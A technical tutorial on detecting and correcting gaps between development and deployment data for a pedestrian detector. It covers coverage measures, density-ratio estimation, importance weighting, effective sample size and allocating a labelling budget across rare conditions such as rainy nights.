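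A value of 0 means that the development set contains every combination found in the sample, and a value of 1 means that it contains none. Swapping the two sets can change the value, which can be useful. In *Assured Autonomy*, Kuhn describes two sets of satellite images used to train models to detect aeroplanes, 21,151 from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. A model trained on the southern images did worse on the northern ones, but a model trained on the northern images did not lose accuracy on the southern ones. Each image had 12 features, each divided into three ranges. Of the pairs of values in the northern images, 12% were missing from the southern ones, but only 2% of the southern pairs were missing from the northern images. This difference in coverage fits the accuracy results, but two data sets are weak evidence for a general rule.

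The measure's main weakness is that it counts a single example as coverage. The pedestrian team has 50 frames of rainy nights, so its coverage difference for weather and time is 0, and the measure misses the worst gap in the data. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) make the same objection. A software fault often appears the first time a test triggers it, but a model learns from repetition, and a single example may not affect it.

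The remedy is to compare frequencies, as Kuhn and colleagues do. The user sets a threshold, and their method flags any combination that is more than that many times as common in one set as in the other. If the team compares shares and sets the threshold at 5, it will flag rainy nights, which have a ratio of 20, but not clear nights, which have a ratio of 4.4. A flag does not prove that the model does badly on that combination. In a pilot study on one open data set, Lanus and colleagues found that uneven frequencies could raise a model's performance as well as lower it, and that adding more data did not always undo the effect.

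Even comparing frequencies can't reveal a combination that is missing from both sets. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a small driving simulation that includes snow under cloud and dry roads in sunshine, but never snow in sunshine. There may also be more combinations than examples, so some differences arise by chance. The road-sign grid in the AMLAS guidance has 16,856 cells, while the pedestrian team has only 10,000 labelled frames.

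The team should also check that its list of regions is complete. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures of coverage proposed by de Gelder and colleagues for automated vehicles. One measures how much of the operating domain a set of recorded scenarios covers, and the other measures how much of the driving data fits the catalogue of scenario types. If a tenth of the deployment frames show fog and the grid has no region for fog, the team should extend the grid before trusting the ratios.

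### Choosing the representation

An experiment by Cody and colleagues shows how much finding sparse regions depends on how the inputs are described. They trained a network on 9,000 upright images of handwritten digits and tested it on images rotated by up to 90 degrees. Accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 17% on digits rotated by 90 degrees. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it uses, and its position in the compressed space of an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them.

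Rotation hardly affects the digit, the loop or the ink, so when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder feature, they found no correlation between coverage and error, even though rotation sharply reduced the classifier's accuracy. With the feature included, the method could identify harder images. At 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of images correctly when the upright data contained all their pairs of feature values, and 18% when at least one pair was new. At 15 degrees, the figures were 96% and 81%.

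Even with the better description, more than two thirds of the images rotated by 90 degrees counted as covered, yet the network got only 21% of those right. The share of new pairs in the rotated images stayed between 5% and 10% at every angle, while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. Coverage was therefore better at sorting the images at a given angle than at measuring how far the data had moved. The method also used the digit itself as a feature, and a team would not know the digit for unlabelled images.

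Learned representations can do better than hand-picked ones. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification* (2023) reports that these metrics anticipate classification better with metric learning, which trains a representation so that similar inputs lie close together. The pedestrian team could use the internal features of its own detector, which are compact and reflect what the detector responds to. But training can also teach a network to ignore some differences between images. A detector that has learned to ignore rain on clear stretches of road may produce similar features for a wet night and a dry night, even if it makes many more errors on the wet one.

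Using several representations is safer than relying on one. Weather, time of day, road type and lighting are easy to interpret and can come from sensors, weather records or captions written by a language model. Features from a large pretrained image model may reveal differences that nobody thought to record. The team can test each representation by removing all the rainy-day frames from a copy of the development set and checking whether the comparison detects the gap. If it doesn't, the team should not use that representation to rule out a shortage of rainy-night frames.

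Where images have no recorded conditions but a simulator is available, developers can start from the conditions they want covered and look for those the training data lack, as Parthasarathy and Johansson did. They trained networks to tell circles from squares using 50,000 hand-drawn shapes, most of them large, bright and central. They then generated 10,000 shapes covering the full range of sizes, positions and brightness they wanted, and treated low confidence as a sign that a shape was unlike anything in the training data. Their best networks separated unfamiliar shapes from familiar ones with an AUC of about 0.85. The approach needs realistic simulated images and a model that is less confident on images unlike its training data. The robot classifier tested by Gu and Easwaran stayed confident on unfamiliar inputs, so it would have missed such gaps.

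### Counting neighbours

Conditions divide the input space by hand. Neighbour counts let the data show where the gaps are. The team chooses a radius or a box size in the feature space, places a box around each deployment input, and counts how many inputs of each kind fall inside. With m_dep deployment inputs and m_dev development inputs in the box, out of totals n_dep and n_dev, the density ratio is roughly

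(m_dep / n_dep) / (m_dev / n_dev).

Suppose a box contains 12 of 2,000 deployment frames and 3 of 10,000 development frames. The ratio of the deployment share to the development share is 0.006/0.0003, or 20. The method gives a ratio for every deployment frame and lists the frames with no development neighbours. The team can look at those frames to see what they have in common, which might be unlit roads.

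The counts become useless when there are too many dimensions. If n points lie evenly in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a box expected to contain k of them needs sides of length

(k/n)^(1/d).

For 10 neighbours out of 10,000 points, this gives:

| Dimensions | Side of the box, as a fraction of the full range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
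| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The box is a small neighbourhood in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it spans 93% of the range of every feature, so the points inside it need not be similar in any useful sense. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 dimensions.

Real images are spread unevenly through the space of possible images, so their neighbours are closer than the table suggests. But comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure similarity. Moving a pedestrian slightly to one side changes many pixels but little that matters, while adding a faint figure in the dark matters but may change very few. The team should therefore use a few well-chosen features to measure distance when counting neighbours, such as the main components of a pretrained model's output.

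Box size also matters. The ratio will be unstable in a small box, which may contain one development frame or none, while a large box will mix rainy nights with dry ones and hide the gap. If a region looks sparse at only one box size, the finding is doubtful.

### Training a classifier to tell the two sets apart

A classifier can estimate the density ratio without any pedestrian labels. The team mixes the development inputs with the deployment sample, marks each input with the set it came from, and trains the classifier to predict that mark. An input's estimated density ratio rises with the predicted probability that it came from deployment.

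*Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives the exact relation from Bayes' rule. Let g(x) be the probability that an input x in the mixture came from deployment. Then

g(x) = n_dep p_dep(x) / (n_dep p_dep(x) + n_dev p_dev(x)).

The probability that it came from development is 1 − g(x). Dividing one by the other gives the odds:

g(x) / (1 − g(x)) = (n_dep / n_dev) × p_dep(x) / p_dev(x).

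The last factor is the density ratio w(x), so

w(x) = (n_dev / n_dep) × g(x) / (1 − g(x)).

The factor n_dev/n_dep corrects for the different sizes of the two sets. The pedestrian team has 10,000 development frames. If its deployment sample has 2,000 frames, the factor is 5. A classifier that knew only the region of each frame would ideally give these results:

| Region | Development frames | Deployment frames | g | Odds | Odds × 5 |
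|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 8,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Rainy day | 1,500 | 400 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| Clear night | 450 | 400 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 4.44 |
| Rainy night | 50 | 200 | 0.80 | 4 | 20 |

The correction is easy to forget. The raw odds for clear nights are below 1, so without it the team would conclude that the development set has plenty of them, when it has less than a quarter of the share it needs. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) points out that the team may also thin out or duplicate either set for training without changing the resulting ratio. It then has to use the new set sizes in the formula, so with 2,000 frames on each side the factor would be 1.

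Two precautions make the estimates more reliable. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) splits the data into folds and scores each fold with a classifier trained on the others, since a classifier can memorise which set its training inputs came from. For video, the team should keep all frames from a drive in the same fold. The classifier must also be *calibrated*, which means, for example, that about 80% of the inputs it gives a probability of 0.8 come from deployment. A classifier can rank inputs well and still be badly calibrated, in which case the formula would give the wrong ratios.

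This approach is popular because it avoids estimating two separate densities. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) notes that the ratio is often easier to estimate than the densities. A simple classifier is sometimes enough. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), logistic regression gives the right ratio when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions. Camera images do not fit such a family, so the team would need a more flexible classifier and would lose that guarantee.

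The estimates are least stable where the ratio is largest. With a factor of 5, a g of 0.95 gives a ratio of 95, and a g of 0.99 gives 495. The classifier's error can easily be as large as the difference between those two probabilities, especially where there are few development examples nearby. *Locally Optimized Random Forests* (2019) shows this instability even with a single input variable: the classifier's estimates followed the general trend of the ratio but had high variance. The team can treat a very high ratio as a sign that development data are sparse, but shouldn't rely on its exact value. It would have to cap such ratios before using them as importance weights.

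The classifier can also separate the two sets for the wrong reason. If the deployment cars have a newer camera, it may rely on the sensor noise and give every deployment frame a probability near 1. The estimated gap would then be enormous everywhere, hiding the shortage of rainy nights. If the classifier separates the two sets almost perfectly, the team should check what it relies on. If the new camera does affect the detector, the difference is real and every region needs fresh data. If it doesn't, the team should choose features that don't depend on the camera.

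### Measuring the whole gap with one number

Sometimes the team only wants to know whether the two sets differ at all. A common measure for this is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares average similarities. The team chooses a similarity function k, called a kernel, and computes

MMD² = average k(deployment, deployment) + average k(development, development) − 2 × average k(deployment, development).

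Each average is over random pairs of inputs. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages agree and the result is zero. To judge whether a value could be due to chance, the team shuffles the inputs between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets differ by at least as much.

MMD gives a single number, which may not reflect the regions that matter most. With the simplest kernel, which is 1 for two frames from the same region and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of the squared differences between each region's development and deployment shares. The table compares MMD² with another common measure, the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which sums deployment share × ln(density ratio) over the regions.

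| Region | Deployment share minus development share | Contribution to MMD² | Contribution to KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | −30 points | 0.090 | −0.24 |
| Rainy day | +5 points | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| Clear night | +15.5 points | 0.024 | 0.30 |
| Rainy night | +9.5 points | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| Total | | 0.126 | 0.42 |

Rainy nights account for only 7% of MMD², and the surplus of clear days for 72%. The KL divergence gives rainy nights far more weight because it uses the ratio of the shares. The team can't tell from either total where the gap is, so it has to look at the individual contributions. For MMD with a smoother kernel, it can do this by comparing each input's average similarity to the development and deployment sets.

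Very different gaps can also have the same total variation distance. Suppose one development set has 0.5% rainy nights where deployment has 10%, and another has 10.5% rainy days where deployment has 20%. In both sets, extra clear days make up the difference and all other conditions are as common as in deployment. The total variation distance is 0.095 for both, but the ratio of deployment density to development density in the sparse region is 20 for the first and 1.9 for the second.

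In the aviation data studied by Stefani and colleagues, the choice of measure changed the conclusion. They had 1.97 million rows of simulated aircraft encounters for each of two collision-avoidance systems. For one variable, the time until the aircraft are closest, the data matched the target distribution almost exactly. The chi-squared test, a standard check of whether counts fit an expected distribution, still rejected the match, because with so many rows it detects even trivial differences. Dividing the chi-squared statistic by the number of rows and taking the square root gives Cramér's V, which does not grow with the size of the data set. Here it was 0.0013, which is negligible.

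The difference in altitude between the aircraft had the opposite problem. The data would have looked good on a simple coverage check, since they spanned 93% of the permitted range and filled 90% of the bins into which Stefani and colleagues had divided it. But in most encounters the aircraft were within 500 feet of each other in altitude, while the target distribution extended to about 2,800 feet in either direction. The KL divergence was 1.04, a "fail" on the scale Stefani and colleagues propose, though Cramér's V was 0.17, which they rate "good". The contributions of individual bins showed that most of the shortage was at differences between a few hundred feet and about 2,000 feet.

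Those verdicts need some caution. The rating scales are engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. The KL divergence becomes infinite when a bin in the target has no data, so Stefani and colleagues gave empty bins a probability of one in a million, and a different choice would have changed the result. They also set the target distributions from expert knowledge and engineering assumptions, so a poor match may mean that the target was wrong. They tested each variable separately and left combinations to another check, so this method alone would pass a development set that had the right amounts of rain and darkness but no rainy nights.

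### How certain is the gap?

The team knows the make-up of its development set exactly, because it can count the frames, but it has only an estimate of the make-up of deployment data. Treating that estimate as exact can make a doubtful gap between the two look certain, or a real gap look negligible.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues deal with this by reporting the gap as a range. They start with a prior guess y for a region's share of deployment and a strength n₀, which is the number of observations that the guess is worth. If k of n deployment observations fall in the region, the updated estimate is

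(n₀ × y + k) / (n₀ + n).

Because the right prior is unknown, the analysis uses a range of priors and reports the lowest and highest results. The priors can come from weather records, traffic surveys or expert opinion.

Their numerical example compares a suite of 1,600 driving scenarios with deployment across 32 combinations of weather, road type, time, traffic and speed. The suite deliberately contains extra difficult scenarios, yet its total variation distance from deployment is between 0.001 and 0.005, which they interpret as close agreement. But the example appears to use the suite's own counts as the observations of deployment. The prior is worth at most 20 observations against the suite's 1,600, so the estimate of deployment is bound to resemble the suite. The published distances imply a total variation distance of about 0.37 between the suite and the prior guess. The example shows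 how the calculation works, but it is not evidence that the suite is representative. Testing that would require deployment observations that were not used to build the data set.

The method is more informative with separate data. Suppose the pedestrian team did not know the deployment shares and had recorded only 40 independent drives, four of them on rainy nights. Experts put the share of rainy nights between 5% and 20%, and the team gives their opinion as much weight as 5 to 20 drives. The updated estimate of the share is then between 8.3% and 13.3%, depending on the prior.

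This range covers only uncertainty about the prior. Forty drives are also a small sample, and 95% intervals that account for the sample size run from roughly 3% to 23%. Rainy nights make up 0.5% of the development set, so their density ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to 46. The team can therefore be sure that rainy nights are sparser in the development set than in deployment, but not by how much.

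Counting frames instead of drives would make the estimate look far more precise than it is, because all the frames from an hour of video come from nearly the same road and weather. The independent unit is closer to a drive, or even a night, since one storm can affect every car in a city. The team should also spread its recordings over the year, because the share of rainy nights varies with the seasons and may change further after release.

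### Ranking the regions

The team can now turn these measurements into an order of priority. A region deserves attention if it is common in deployment, sparse in the development set, and costly to get wrong. A simple score multiplies the three:

score = share of deployment × density ratio × consequence of an error.

The procedure has six steps.

1. Define the regions from recorded conditions and their combinations. Add any groups that the neighbour counts or the classifier found.
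2. Look at a few dozen frames from each new group, to make sure that it reflects a real condition and not a change of camera or file format.
3. Estimate each region's share of deployment, with a range, and count its development labels.
4. Set aside every region that has no development labels, and judge it separately.
5. Give each region a consequence weight, agreed with the people responsible for safety before anyone sees the scores.
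6. Calculate the scores for the sparse regions, and repeat the calculation at both ends of each range.

Suppose the pedestrian detector's team gives an error on a wet road twice the weight of an error on a dry one, because a car takes longer to stop when the road is wet.

| Region | Share of deployment | Development labels | Density ratio | Consequence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy night | 10% | 50 | 20 | 2 | 4.0 |
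| Clear night | 20% | 450 | 4.44 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Rainy day | 20% | 1,500 | 1.33 | 2 | 0.53 |

Clear days are not on the list because they are not sparse. The scores rank the regions for examination. They are not proportions for dividing the budget, because they leave out how hard each region is and how much the model can carry over from other regions. When two scores are close, the team should start with the region that has fewer labels.

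Multiplying the three factors can also give a rare disaster a low score. The severe crashes missing from the fleet data were a small share of all crashes but caused most of the deaths. The team should keep a region on the list, whatever its score, if an error there could kill many people. Similarly, Stefani and colleagues allow a stricter limit on the mismatch for variables that matter more for safety.

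The final step shows whether the ranking is reliable. With only 40 recorded drives, the share of rainy nights could be as low as 3%, which would reduce their score to 0.36, below that of clear nights. At a share of 23%, their score would be about 21. The team would benefit from recording more drives before it uses that ranking to allocate its budget.

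## Reweighting the labels already held

A team can correct for differences in shares between the development set and deployment without collecting more labels, by weighting each labelled example by its density ratio. This *importance weighting* gives estimates that are right on average, but a single estimate can be far off when a few examples have much of the total weight.

### Why the weights work

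The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction is. For an error rate, it is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Write ℓ(x) for the model's average loss on inputs at x. If the team multiplies the loss by the density ratio and averages over the development distribution, it gets

∫ p_dev(x) × [p_dep(x) / p_dev(x)] × ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p_dep(x) × ℓ(x) dx.

The development density cancels, leaving the deployment loss on the right-hand side. For the pedestrian detector, the integral becomes a sum over regions. Rainy nights contribute 0.5% × 20 × 30%, or 3 points, to this sum, the same as in deployment.

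The derivation needs two conditions. First, ℓ(x) must be the same in development and deployment, which covariate shift guarantees. Second, as *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) states for importance sampling in general, the source density must be positive wherever the target density is. Suppose fog makes up 2% of deployment, the development set has none, and the detector is wrong on half of all foggy frames. Those errors add one percentage point to deployment error, which no weighting of the other frames can recover. The average weight can provide a clue that fog is missing, because the true density ratio averages 1 over the development distribution when the second condition holds, but would average 0.98 here. Many teams rescale their weights to average 1, which removes this clue.

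Using one weight per region also assumes that the frames inside a region have the same make-up in both sets. If all the rainy-night test frames show drizzle under street lamps, giving them a weight of 20 makes them stand in for downpours on unlit roads as well.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, applied the same identity to model fitting by multiplying each training example's log-likelihood by a weight before maximising the total. With enough data, the density ratio is the best weight if the model is misspecified, and equal weights are best if it is correct. At moderate sample sizes, the best choice lies in between. A straight line fitted to a curve, for example, must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A correct model can fit well everywhere, so unequal weights only make its estimates noisier.

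### The detector's reweighted test score

The pedestrian team has 1,000 test labels. Weighting them is the same as multiplying each region's observed error rate by its share of deployment and adding the results. Over repeated samples, the weighted estimate averages 7.0%, while the plain test score averages 2.95%. The weighted estimate's standard error is the square root of the sum of q² × e × (1 − e)/n over the regions, where q is a region's share of deployment, e is its error rate and n is its number of test labels.

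| Region | Test labels | Weight | Rise in the estimate from one more error | Standard error from this region alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 800 | 0.625 | 0.06 points | 0.25 points |
| Rainy day | 150 | 1.33 | 0.13 points | 0.36 points |
| Clear night | 45 | 4.44 | 0.44 points | 0.89 points |
| Rainy night | 5 | 20 | 2.0 points | 2.05 points |
| All regions | 1,000 | | | 2.3 points |

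The five rainy-night frames account for about 80% of the variance. If the observed error rates in the other regions equal their true rates, the estimate is 4% when the detector gets all five frames right, 6% with one error, 8% with two and 10% with three.

### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* expresses this loss of precision as a number of labels. It is the number of labels drawn directly from deployment that would give an equally precise estimate. The usual approximation uses only the weights:

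effective sample size ≈ (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the detector this is 1,000² / 3,468, or about 288. So the 1,000 test labels are worth roughly 288 labels from deployment.

Even that figure is too high. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that the approximation ignores the quantity being averaged, so the same weights can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. A random sample of 288 deployment labels would estimate a 7% error rate with a standard error of 1.5 points. The weighted estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, which a random sample of only about 125 deployment labels would match. The approximation is too high because the detector makes most errors on the frames with the largest weights.

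According to Elvira and colleagues, the approximation has two other weaknesses. It can never fall below 1, so it cannot show that an estimate has infinite variance. It also doesn't take the examples themselves into account. Five rainy-night frames from one drive would give the same 288 as frames from five different nights, although the frames from one drive contain much less information. A low value is therefore a useful warning, but a high one gives little assurance that the estimate is reliable.

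The choice of features also affects the result. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, prove that adding features to the density ratio can never raise the effective sample size in the large-sample limit, and may lower it. Suppose half the deployment cars have a new camera, but it took only 10% of the development frames, and both shares are the same in every region. Including the camera in the weights would cut the effective sample size from 288 to about 104. If the camera makes no difference to the detector's errors, the team loses that precision without any benefit. Leaving out a feature that does affect the errors would be worse, because the average loss at given values of the remaining features would no longer be the same in both sets.

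### A bound based on the squared weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), show how the spread of the weights limits what a team can guarantee. Their key quantity is the *second moment* of the weights, E[w²], which is the average squared weight over the development distribution. For one fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

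deployment loss ≤ weighted loss + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] ln(1/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of labels and M is the largest possible weight. For the detector, M is 20 and E[w²] is 3.47. At 95% confidence the two added terms are 4 and 14 points, so a weighted test error of 7% guarantees only that deployment error is below about 25%. Choosing among 100 candidate models on the same test labels raises the total margin from 18 points to 33.

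The bound is loose because it covers the worst placement of the errors, but it depends on the right quantity. Maia Polo and Vicente show that the effective sample size approaches n/E[w²] as the sample grows, so the last term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the effective sample size. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows with the second moment, so a better proof could not remove the dependence in general.

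Even if the weights have no upper limit, a guarantee still holds as long as their second moment is finite, though it converges more slowly. For two normal distributions, the second moment is finite only if the development data's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the deployment data's. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios on either side of this threshold, using mixtures of normal distributions. Weighted learning soon found a good classifier at a ratio of 0.75, but at 0.3 the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training examples, because a few extreme points carried nearly all the weight.

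### Clipping and flattening

Shrinking the largest weights can make a weighted estimate steadier but adds some bias. *Clipping* replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. *Flattening* raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the weights unchanged and 0 makes them all equal. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) also describes *relative weights*, which divide the density ratio w by (1 − λ) + λw and so never exceed 1/λ.

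The table shows the results of applying these methods to the detector's test set, dividing by the total weight each time. The last column combines bias and standard error into one typical error, the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Weights | Weight of a rainy-night frame | Expected estimate | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full density ratio | 20 | 7.0% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
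| Clipped at 10 | 10 | 5.8% | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Clipped at 5 | 5 | 5.1% | 1.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Relative, λ = 0.1 | 6.9 | 5.1% | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Flattened, λ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1% | 0.8 points | 3.1 points |
| Equal weights | 1 | 2.95% | 0.5 points | 4.1 points |

A cap of 10 gives the smallest typical error, but the improvement is modest, and the team could not have found the best cap without knowing the true error rates. Every method that shrinks the weights also makes the detector look safer than it is, because rainy nights have the largest weight and the highest error rate. The full weights, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty, are the better choice for a reported test score. The team can also calculate a clipped estimate as a check. If it is much lower than the full-weight estimate, the result depends on a few labels.

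Clipping is easier to justify in training, where the aim is a better model and some bias may be acceptable, but it does not always help. Cortes and colleagues found that clipping had no effect in their experiment until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then it made the classifier worse. They expect clipping to be less useful when large weights are real than when they come from errors in estimating the ratio. In the same experiment, grouping the examples by weight and giving each group its average weight produced faster learning than using the full weights.

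### Weights in deep networks

Shimodaira's results suggest that weights matter most when a model cannot fit all its training data, but a large neural network often can. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much weights matter in that case. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, this effect had largely disappeared.

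The networks had also come to make similar predictions image by image. Byrd and Lipton trained nine networks with each of 17 weightings and took a majority vote within each weighting. On average, 82% of the 17 votes agreed on a test image. Networks that shared a weighting but had different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The majority votes smooth out some random variation, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that the weights mattered more than chance. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases.

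The usual training loss explains the fading. For an example that the network already classifies correctly with a margin m, the loss is close to e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)).

A weight of 20 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln 20, or about 3. That matters when margins are around 5, but hardly at all when they are in the hundreds. Once a network has separated its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by increasing every margin, and the weights matter less as the margins grow.

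*L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large network parameters, limits this growth. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the weights' effect, as did *batch normalisation*, which rescales the signals between layers. *Dropout*, which switches off random units during training, did not. Relying on L2 regularisation is awkward in practice because the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty unrelated to the density ratio.

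Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a theory that both supports and limits the finding. For a linear classifier on separable data, they prove that the weights do not change the boundary the classifier eventually approaches. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln t after t training steps. Increasing training from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound, so weights can still influence any network that stops training after a realistic time. If the data are not fully separable, the weights permanently shift the solution for the part that the classifier cannot separate. They also derive a bound for nonlinear networks in which the weights affect performance in deployment. Their experiments used small artificial data sets and a network with five hidden units, so they give little idea of how large these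 effects are in a modern detector.

Byrd and Lipton weighted by class, which corrects label shift. The mechanism should be the same for weights based on weather and darkness, but there is little direct evidence. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with weights up to 128 to 1, and the networks' predictions converged after about 230 passes through the data. L2 regularisation again restored some of the weights' effect when the classes were balanced, but it did not help when one class had up to 16 times as many training examples as the other.

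Vo then tried covariate shift. The network had to separate animals from vehicles, and the mix of cats and dogs, or of cars and trucks, differed between training and test data. Weighted training, unweighted training and training without any shift all scored about 50% on the test data, no better than guessing. Because the network failed to learn the task even without a shift, the experiment cannot show whether weighting helps. Vo also suspects that the data were unsuitable.

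A more promising approach estimates the density ratio from a small set of learned features, so differences irrelevant to the label no longer affect the weights. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train a network to extract features that predict the label, estimate the ratio in those features, and then fit a weighted classifier. They prove that this can reduce error even when the true ratio is known, provided the features keep all the input's information about the label.

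They compared the method with three variants on six data sets, and the method had the highest average accuracy on all six. On one artificial data set it reached 91.1%, compared with 84.8% for the same features without weights and 81.6% with weights estimated from the original inputs. On Office-Caltech, a collection of object photographs from four sources, it beat the unweighted variant by only 2.3 points. The experiments used flattened weights, but the proofs are for unflattened ones.

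The gains did not carry over reliably to pretrained networks. Jiao and colleagues also trained on three of the four Office-Caltech sources at a time and tested on the fourth. Starting from pretrained networks, their method did worse than all ten comparison methods, including ordinary unweighted training, on three of the four test sources. On photographs from Amazon, for example, it scored 85.9% against 95.8% for unweighted training. The sources may also differ in ways other than covariate shift, so the result does not isolate the effect of weighting, but it gives a team with a pretrained detector little reason to expect much from the method.

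The pedestrian detector has 45 rainy-night training frames, each with a weight of 20. Once it classifies all 45 correctly and with large margins, the weights have little further effect, and they cannot add the pedestrians and road conditions missing from those frames. Weighted training still takes little effort to try, with L2 regularisation or early stopping. Weights are more likely to help a small classifier fitted to fixed features, since it usually cannot fit every example.

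The team can compare the weighted and unweighted detectors using *importance-weighted cross-validation*, which multiplies each held-out error by its density ratio. On the 9,000 training frames, this would use 45 rainy-night labels instead of five and reduce the standard error from 2.3 points to about 0.8. The team should keep frames from the same drive together, and should expect a somewhat optimistic result if it has already tuned the detector on the training frames. Kimura and Hino also cite experiments in which weighted estimates of a model's error were consistently too low.

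### Choosing between reweighting and new labels

Before it reweights, the team should decide how precise the answer has to be, since no single effective sample size is enough for every purpose. After reweighting, it should buy labels in any of these cases:

- Part of deployment has no development examples. The weights cannot represent it at all, however large the effective sample size looks.
- The effective sample size is too small for the decision. Where the team has rough error rates for each region, it should calculate the standard error directly, because the approximation based on weights alone can be too generous.
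- A few labels dominate. With weights that average 1, one error changes the estimate by its weight divided by the number of test labels. If one or two such changes could reverse the decision, the estimate is too fragile.

Suppose the company will release the detector only if it is confident that deployment error is below 10%. With a weighted estimate of 7% and a standard error of 2.3 points, the 95% interval extends to about 11.5%, and two more errors on rainy-night frames would raise the estimate itself to 11%. The team needs more rainy-night test labels. Another 45 would reduce the standard error to about 1.2 points and the upper end of the interval to about 9.3%, if the estimate stayed at 7%.

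Rainy days do not need new test labels for this decision, since one error there changes the estimate by only 0.13 points. The 45 labels for clear nights are enough for the overall figure, but they leave a standard error of about 4.5 points on the error rate for clear nights alone. If the company also sets a limit for night driving, it will have to buy labels for clear nights too.

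## Dividing the labelling budget between regions

Suppose the pedestrian team can buy 1,000 new labels. It has to decide how many to use for testing and how many for training, then how to divide each set among the four regions. Test labels are most useful where they make the error estimate more precise, and training labels are most useful where they lower the error, so the team will usually divide the two sets differently.

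### How many labels to use for testing

Only training labels improve the detector, but without enough test labels the team can't tell whether it is fit for release or whether retraining has helped. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020), a method for deciding how much training data to collect for each region, assumes that developers already have enough held-out examples to measure the error in every region. Its experiments used 500 per region, which for the detector would mean 2,000 labels, twice the whole budget.

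The release decision is a more practical guide. If the estimated error is far from the release limit, more test labels are unlikely to change the decision, so training is the better use of the money. If the estimate is close to the limit, the team needs a more precise one. The table shows how the standard error of the estimated deployment error falls as the team buys more test labels, assuming it divides them optimally between regions.

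| New test labels | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error (points) | 2.3 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

The first 100 test labels remove more than half of the standard error, which makes the estimate precise enough to check against the company's release limit of 10%. But the team also wants to check that retraining works, and on the assumptions set out below, 600 training labels might lower deployment error by only about 1.4 points. With a standard error of 0.97 points before and after retraining, the team could easily miss a fall that small. It therefore uses 400 labels for testing and 600 for training. Using 800 for testing would reduce the standard error by only 0.13 points and leave 200 for training.

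### Neyman allocation

As before, q is a region's share of deployment, e its error rate and n its number of test labels. The standard deviation of the loss within the region is s = √(e(1 − e)). The variance of the estimated deployment error is the sum of q²s²/n over the regions. One more label in a region lowers this variance by

q²s²/n − q²s²/(n + 1) = q²s² / (n(n + 1)).

If this gain is larger in one region than in another, the team can improve the estimate by moving a label from the second region to the first. The gains are therefore about equal in the best division. Since n(n + 1) is close to n², n is then proportional to q × s. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934.

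Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) show in *TS-Neyman* that a team can reach the best division by buying labels one at a time, always in the region where the next label lowers the variance most. The team accounts for labels it already holds by starting from its current counts. The detector has 800 test labels for clear days and five for rainy nights, so the next rainy-night label lowers the variance about 9,000 times as much as another clear-day label. The first 30 new labels all go to rainy nights. After that the team buys for clear nights too, and rainy days get their first new label only after about 315 purchases.

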